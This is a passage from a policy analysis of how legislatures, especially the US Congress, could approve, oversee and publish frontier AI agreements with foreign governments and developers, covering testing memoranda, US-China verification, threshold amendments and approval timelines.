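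Developers may also be less candid if they expect publication. A company that finds a dangerous flaw may tell officials sooner if its competitors and customers won't hear about it immediately, and officials may give blunter advice if their drafts stay private. These are reasons to keep incident reports and discussions before a decision confidential, but not final rules, which are the same for everyone. Britain's experience is some evidence that companies will sign a published text, though its memoranda contain few terms they would want to hide.

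Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a more difficult question. An organisation with early access to a powerful model is an attractive target for thieves and may be easier to break into than the developer, so the government could reasonably withhold the names until the model is released. But early access could also be a valuable favour, and Allen worries that the administration might use the process to reward some companies and punish others. Publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners would help only a little, because favouritism usually shows in individual decisions, so a congressional committee would have to see the names to check for it.

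None of these arguments justifies keeping the text from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act expressly does not authorise withholding information from Congress, and many committees handle classified documents. But the Act does not require the executive to volunteer anything. A committee can ask for the framework and may eventually issue a subpoena, which usually needs the support of the majority party and can lead to a long dispute.

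Confidentiality may also reduce the number of models the government can test, because fewer companies may volunteer for a review if they do not know what it involves. The 28 organisations warned that sharing a framework only with the largest developers could entrench those developers' position. That risk exists even if every official acts in good faith, because companies that have seen the framework can design their next models around its rules while their competitors have to guess what the rules are.

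### When a voluntary agreement stops being voluntary

The case for publishing the framework is stronger if companies cannot really refuse it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. This shows that the government had strong powers over these companies, and a developer might volunteer for review to stay on good terms with it. It does not show that officials would punish a company for declining a review under the framework, which was still unfinished.

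In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court considered how much enforcement matters. After American officials sought limits on steel exports to the United States, Japanese and European producers wrote to the secretary of state that they intended to limit them. A consumer group argued that the executive had bypassed the procedures Congress had set for restricting imports.

The court rejected this argument by two votes to one, largely because the government had no legal penalty to use against a producer that shipped more steel than it had promised. By the same reasoning, a president can accept a voluntary promise from an American or foreign AI developer without asking Congress. The ruling would give much less support to a review that officials enforced by threatening to take a model offline, and they would need a law that allowed the threat.

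The accord promises that the companies will meet regularly to set standards, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. The consumer group in the steel case had originally included an antitrust claim, and Congress later passed a law protecting the participants in the steel arrangements from antitrust penalties. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord might signal that federal antitrust enforcers would tolerate cooperation on AI safety. But a president's signature does not change the law, and a private company could still sue. A statute would better protect AI developers that wanted to agree on slower training.

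### Why a foreign developer's deal may be reportable

The Case-Zablocki Act's reporting duty can extend to non-binding instruments with foreign companies, but not with American ones. Suppose Mistral AI, a French developer, and Anthropic, an American one, each signed the same non-binding memorandum with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promising access to new models 30 days before release. Only the memorandum with Mistral could fall under the reporting duty.

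The State Department would have to report the Mistral memorandum if officials judged it significant for foreign policy or a committee leader asked for it, and would then have to publish it unless an exemption applied. Neither requirement would apply to the Anthropic memorandum, even if Anthropic's models were more capable and its testing mattered more to national security.

| Feature | Memorandum with Mistral | Same memorandum with Anthropic |
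|---|---|---|
| Made with a foreign entity | Yes | No |
| Report to Congress | Required if significant or if a committee leader requests it | Not required by the Act |
| Publication | Required if reportable, unless an exemption applies | Not required by the Act |
| Freedom of Information Act request | Possible | Possible |

The difference fits the Act's purpose of letting Congress follow dealings with other countries, but it makes much less sense for overseeing AI. A member of Congress would have a right to learn about testing of a less capable French model but not of the most capable American one.

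A company's structure could also determine whether the Act covers an agreement. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a memorandum signed by its British subsidiary might count as foreign. Mistral might avoid the Act by signing through an American subsidiary. Ghana's Supreme Court addressed this problem by examining who owned and controlled a company, but American officials would have to decide whether to read "foreign entities" the same way.

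If a foreign developer joined the review framework on the same terms as American companies, the State Department might have to send those terms to Congress, which has no right to receive them while every participant is American. The administration could resist by saying that the terms had no significant effect on foreign policy, though a committee leader could overcome that objection with a written request. It could also point to the NSA's part in the reviews and rely on the Act's exclusion for defence and intelligence agencies.

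A legally enforceable contract might fall outside the Act. A contract between the US government and Mistral would not be an international agreement, because Mistral is not a state, and it might not be a non-binding instrument either, because a court could enforce it. Congress could then have less right to see an enforceable contract than a non-binding one. If the government paid for the testing, the contract would normally appear in federal spending records, but early-access deals often involve no payment.

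These gaps would matter under the example agreement between the United States and China, which would require Washington to declare American companies' training runs. The government might already have some of this information from voluntary testing, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. To tell China the size and dates of a training run, the government would therefore need the company's consent or a law allowing disclosure. If the consent was in an unpublished testing agreement, neither China's negotiators nor most members of Congress would know whether the United States could keep its promise.

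## Applying approval and disclosure rules to frontier AI agreements

Under present American law, a president could put parts of the example agreement into effect without a vote, and some of them without telling the foreign affairs committees. The case for changing this rests on four premises:

1. Agreements on frontier AI can affect people's security and rights as much as laws do.
2. A government should not make commitments of that weight without its legislature's consent.
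3. A legislature can decide soon enough for the agreement still to be useful.
4. Legislators can learn enough to decide without ruining the verification.
5. Governments should therefore need their legislature's consent for such agreements.

### Testing the argument

The example agreement would bring foreign inspectors into private buildings and reveal companies' plans to a rival state, though it hardly seems to restrain anyone, since a company may train whatever it likes after giving notice. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, without a Senate vote, to give notice of missile launches, but those missiles belonged to governments.

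*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. Its full draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require each state to punish prohibited research. Inspectors might interview former AI researchers and track where they work. Few democracies would let a minister impose such rules domestically without a statute. But a hotline for AI incidents puts no duties on the public, so the first premise does not justify a parliamentary vote on it.

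The claim that major commitments need consent is harder to defend if a vote could block an agreement that would prevent a disaster. Scher and colleagues argue in the conference version of their paper that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who agrees might think it reckless to let 34 senators stop a treaty. But a president who avoided the vote would still need Congress to fund the inspectors and impose legal obligations on companies, and the next president could withdraw from the agreement. People also disagree about the size of the risk and how much the agreement would reduce it, and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements. The objection is a good reason to prefer simple majorities in both houses to a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

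Congress is slow. Two House members released a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026, then split it up to avoid sending a single bill through as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the resulting bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

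The US Senate voted on the ABM Treaty 69 days after it was signed, the INF Treaty after 171 days and New START after 258, but it took more than four years to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A legislature can therefore decide within months when its leaders want a decision. A law that guarantees a vote by a fixed date would prevent the longest delays, though it could also lead to an earlier rejection.

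The way intelligence agencies share information is an obstacle to disclosure. Scher and colleagues suggest that their treaty's research division could adapt the "third party rule", which forbids an agency from passing on information it receives without the originator's permission. They note that this may include passing it to oversight bodies. If the example agreement copied this rule, China could stop Congress from reading a report on a Chinese data centre. The advance consent that would let a few legislators see confidential arrangements should therefore also cover the secretariat's reports.

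No such clause would cover a spy's tip about an undeclared cluster, which an agency will show to very few legislators, if any. Before they vote, legislators can judge an agreement's terms well, but they will depend partly on the executive's word about whether the other side is hiding chips.

The argument supports requiring a parliamentary vote on agreements that bring in inspectors, bind companies or restrict training, but only a duty to report lighter arrangements.

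### What lawmakers and researchers have proposed

None of the main American proposals would give Congress a vote on an agreement about training AI. The closest is a House bill from Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, planned for introduction on 22 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with China, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The negotiations would cover subjects including model testing, independent audits and incident reporting. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

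The bill would improve oversight mainly by requiring the State and Commerce departments to update Congress every month. The Case-Zablocki Act also requires monthly reports, but only on texts that officials have already signed or finalised. The bill's updates would reach Congress during the talks, while the terms could still change. The bill also bars participants from sharing sensitive national security information. That is sensible for early technical talks, but negotiators would need an exception to exchange registers that listed military data centres.

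Two letters from members of Congress preceded the September summit. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration for shared safety standards, "red lines" and a standing crisis channel, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Five days later, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators called for a formal agreement with "technological verification", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Neither the House Democrats' summary nor the published passages of the senators' letter mentions a vote in Congress. The 17 senators make up a third of a simple Senate majority and about a quarter of the number needed to approve a treaty.

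*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a more drastic bill. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules, and make it US policy to pursue international agreements with the same aim. The summary does not explain who would approve those agreements.

Because of this silence, a president could treat an instruction to pursue or negotiate an agreement as permission to conclude it without Congress's approval, which the sponsors may not intend. The State Department already bases some executive agreements on statutes that do not mention agreements. The sponsors could prevent this outcome by adding one sentence stating that the act authorises talks but that no resulting agreement may take effect until Congress approves it.

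The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, concerns agreements with companies. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on how much AI research their models do without human review. The release describes this as adding transparency to testing agreements, but the information would go to the evaluators, and the release mentions no duty to show the agreements to Congress or the public.

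One bill, from Ami Bera and Raja Krishnamoorthi, would block exports of advanced AI chips to China unless both the executive and Congress approved the transaction, according to the Office of Rep. Ami Bera's *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*. It covers any chip with a processing score above 2,400, and Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824. The executive now decides on these exports alone. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to such chips, including through rented computers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If American negotiators offered China chips in return for inspections, the bill would give Congress a vote on the chips but not on the inspections.

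| Proposal | Approval by a legislature | Reports to legislators | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Not mentioned in the articles on governance, amendment and withdrawal | Information goes to the US and Chinese governments | A public statement for any use of force; other disclosures at the Director-General's discretion |
| Liccardo-Kiley bill | None in press accounts | Monthly updates on the talks | None in press accounts |
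| Senators' letter | None in the published passages | None in the published passages | None in the published passages |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None in the sponsors' release | None in the sponsors' release | None in the sponsors' release |
| Chip export bill | Congress and the executive must both approve | The vote itself informs Congress | None in the sponsors' release |

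Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China can amend any part of the treaty by consensus, without any country ratifying the changes. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But the American member of the council would presumably act for the president, so after the Senate had approved the original text, the two governments could rewrite its central ban without another Senate vote. Other countries' parliaments would have approved a treaty that two foreign governments could change without their consent. The constitutions of Germany and the Netherlands would make such an arrangement very difficult.

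Legislators may fund work on international AI agreements before any of these rules apply. A draft House spending bill for 2027 would fund work on "verification approaches for potential international agreements", according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*. The bill would also require a State Department report on China's AI within 180 days of enactment.

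None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which should help the sponsors, most of whom are Democrats. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which would be a convenient time to add the missing rules on approval.

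### Designing the rule

A rule should cover agreements according to what they do, since a government can choose their title and legal form. It could apply to any understanding with another country that does at least one of these things:

- lets foreign officials inspect a site or receive records from it
- puts duties on companies or researchers
- restricts training runs or requires notice of them
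- gives another government private information about a company's models

Binding agreements of this kind would need a vote. For non-binding ones, Congress could require a report and withhold the powers and money to carry them out until it had voted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the United States and China agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. If that memorandum dealt with AI training and was non-binding, the Case-Zablocki Act's defence exclusion could keep it from the foreign affairs committees. Under the rule proposed here, the Pentagon would have to show it to at least the armed services committees.

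The best time for a vote is after signature, when the text is final, and before the state is bound. A vote before signature would give legislators more influence over the terms, but it would also show the other side which concessions the legislators would accept, and the text might change afterwards. American trade law had a compromise until 2021, under which the president had to tell Congress 90 days before signing a trade agreement and publish the text 60 days before. Congress then voted on a bill to carry out the agreement, with no amendments allowed. Members could therefore object before signature without renegotiating the agreement on the floor.

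Congress could also grant authority in advance. It might allow an agreement with a threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, equal access for both sides, and no more than 20 surprise inspections a year in the United States, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An agreement within these limits would take effect after a 30-day wait, and any other would need a vote. But Chinese negotiators would read the limits too, and would probably open by asking for all 20 inspections. Advance authority is therefore best suited to a crisis in which a few months' delay would be dangerous.

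Countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it. This can commit a state to far more than its parliament expects. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on the provisional application to order Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

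For the example agreement, provisional application should cover only steps that the governments can stop without much loss. They could train inspectors, agree on a format for declarations and give notice of their own agencies' training runs. Until the vote, they should not send inspectors into private data centres or share site lists with each other. A limit of 180 days would keep provisional application from replacing the vote.

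Scher and colleagues' draft has no expiry date. It relies on a review conference every three years and requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. An expiry date would suit the example agreement better because that agreement's threshold becomes outdated. Congress could guarantee a vote on renewal six months before the agreement expires, to reduce the risk that a small group of senators lets a working agreement lapse.

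A closed committee can review details that the public should not see, but it should not vote on behalf of the whole legislature, because its members may grow close to the officials they oversee and cannot explain a secret decision to voters. It should check the confidential papers for hidden promises and report to other members before the legislature votes. The senior minority member should be able to make a separate statement.

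Finally, an undisclosed side agreement should have no effect to the extent that it weakens the published text. Denying effect to every undisclosed agreement would tempt governments to keep an agreement secret and later use the secrecy as an excuse to break it. If a secret agreement exempted three data centres, for example, the exemption would fail and the published duty to declare their runs would remain. Ghana's courts make the company bear the loss from an unapproved contract, whereas this rule would take the exemption away from the government that wanted it.

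A ban on secret changes has limits under international law, because two states can always change an agreement between them, even one that contains such a ban. The ban would have to depend on the people who carry out the agreement. The example agreement could require its secretariat to follow only texts that both legislatures had received, so its staff would keep asking about the three data centres. American law could also forbid officials to spend money or waive a company's duties under an undisclosed text.

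### Changing the threshold

An agreement on training runs will need to update its threshold more often than legislatures can hold votes. Shipping treaties have had the same problem. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and a series of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never got enough. Under the 1974 convention, a technical amendment instead takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

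The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar route for technical changes to its annexes, which Scher and colleagues cite as a possible model. The treaty organisation's executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change, the parties have another 90 days to object. The change normally takes effect 180 days after approval, so even an uncontested change can take about a year.

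A change can take much longer if there is an objection. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding to the convention's list a family of nerve agents that included the one used in Salisbury, England, that March. The council backed the proposal in January 2019, but after an objection it went to the full conference, which adopted it that November. It took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after it was proposed. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a threshold that took as long to change would be out of date by a factor of about six by the time it changed.

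The draft treaty allows much faster changes. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General of its technical body can change a threshold immediately. To last longer than 30 days, the change needs the Executive Council's approval, and either the United States or China can veto it. An emergency change could make a company's training run illegal at once. The same power would be easier to accept in the example agreement, where a lower threshold would only require more companies to give notice.

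American courts might not enforce a threshold set by an international body. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled that decisions made by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer after the United States ratified it were not binding domestic law. It did so partly because treating them as binding would raise serious doubts about whether Congress could give such power to an international body. Congress could solve this by requiring the Commerce Department to adopt as a regulation any new threshold that falls within a range set by statute.

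A workable set of procedures for the example agreement would be:

| Change | How it takes effect | Role of the legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| To a number between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | After 90 days, unless either government objects | They receive the proposal on the first day |
| Emergency reduction within that range | Immediately, for 30 days | Their closed committees learn of it the same day |
| To a number outside that range | After both countries approve | They vote again |

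With only two parties, each can still block a change to a threshold. If neither objects, the change can take effect even when both legislatures are busy with other matters. But Congress could force a reluctant president to object only by passing a law over the president's veto, so the limits of the range are its main protection. At a threefold annual improvement, a tenfold range would last about two years and one month, so a two-year agreement would return to Congress shortly before the negotiators ran out of room to adjust it.

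### From signature to inspection

Suppose again that the two countries sign the example agreement on 10 March 2027, which is an optimistic date. According to CBS News, President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was also reluctant to share information because he thought the United States was at least a year ahead of China.

Earlier talks suggest that negotiation may take longer than approval. The United States and China first discussed AI risk at a high level in California in November 2023, then held technical talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. A year of talks produced one promise, the November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which has no inspectors to verify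 compliance.

The timeline below is based on what happened after past agreements were signed. On the fast route, Congress approves the agreement and creates the record-keeping duties in one statute. This takes 127 days, the time between the signing of the 1972 interim agreement on missiles and the enactment of the joint resolution approving it. On the slow route, the Senate takes as long as it did to approve New START, and Congress then takes about 18 months to pass the domestic law, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. On both routes, the agreement takes effect only after each country has confirmed that it has completed its domestic procedures.

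| Step | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 10 March 2027 | 10 March 2027 |
| Text reaches Congress | 15 March 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| China's Standing Committee decides | Late April 2027 | Late December 2027 |
| Congress or the Senate approves | 15 July 2027 | 23 November 2027 |
| American law on company duties is in place | 15 July 2027 | May 2029 |
| Agreement can take effect | July 2027 | May 2029 |

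The Chinese dates depend on politics more than on procedure. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so leaders who wanted quick approval could put the agreement on the April agenda. The slow date applies if Beijing waits for the Senate's vote and acts at the next session. China and the United States coordinated in September 2016, when they formally joined the Paris climate agreement on the same day.

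Congress would find it hard to match the pace of the 1972 resolution, which put no duties on companies. It could do so only if committees drafted the domestic law during the negotiations, which is another reason to give them monthly updates.

On the fast route, the vote would probably not delay inspections. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip registers and counts would take under a year to prepare, so they could be ready by March 2028 if preparations began at signature. Congress would have finished eight months earlier. If officials could spend nothing until Congress had voted, inspections might not begin until the summer of 2028, so it would be worth paying for preparations during the provisional period.

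On the slow route, registers and trained inspectors could sit idle for more than a year. The agreement would also outlast the signing president's term, which ends in January 2029, and a successor could decline to complete it without having to withdraw.

New models come out much faster than either route can be completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already worrying officials before the executive order of June 2026. By November the company had introduced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly one new version every two months. At that rate it would release about two more versions during the fast route and 13 during the slow one. Without declaring any of them, a site with 100,000 chips could complete four consecutive training runs at the example threshold during the fast route and 27 during the slow one.

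Once in force, the agreement would cover each new run above the threshold automatically, so a legislature would not need to vote every two months. The delay matters mainly because the agreement would not cover runs completed before it took effect. The two governments could reduce that gap by giving notice voluntarily while their legislatures deliberated.

### A faster procedure for companies

Agreements with companies can take effect in days. On 4 September 2026, legislators who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked leading developers for an independently verified agreement to pace their work (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). The White House accord of 29 September included outside auditors but no commitment on pace. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI also joined Anthropic that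 month in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. No legislature had to approve any of this, and none could have stopped the companies from changing their minds.

Suppose a developer gives the US government a new model 30 days before it plans to release it. Congress could not approve a separate contract in that time. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with safety rules for the largest models, was introduced on 23 July 2026, and Saxena reports that one of the lawmakers behind the package was hoping for a hearing in November, more than three months later. If a vote on each testing contract took six months, the developer might have released three newer versions before Congress voted on the first.

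Congress could avoid this delay by approving a standard contract, which it could do by July 2027 if it moved at the pace of the fast route. After that, officials could begin testing on the day a developer signed, send the contract to a closed committee within five days, and publish its main terms when the model went on sale. Only a special favour to the developer would have to wait for a vote.
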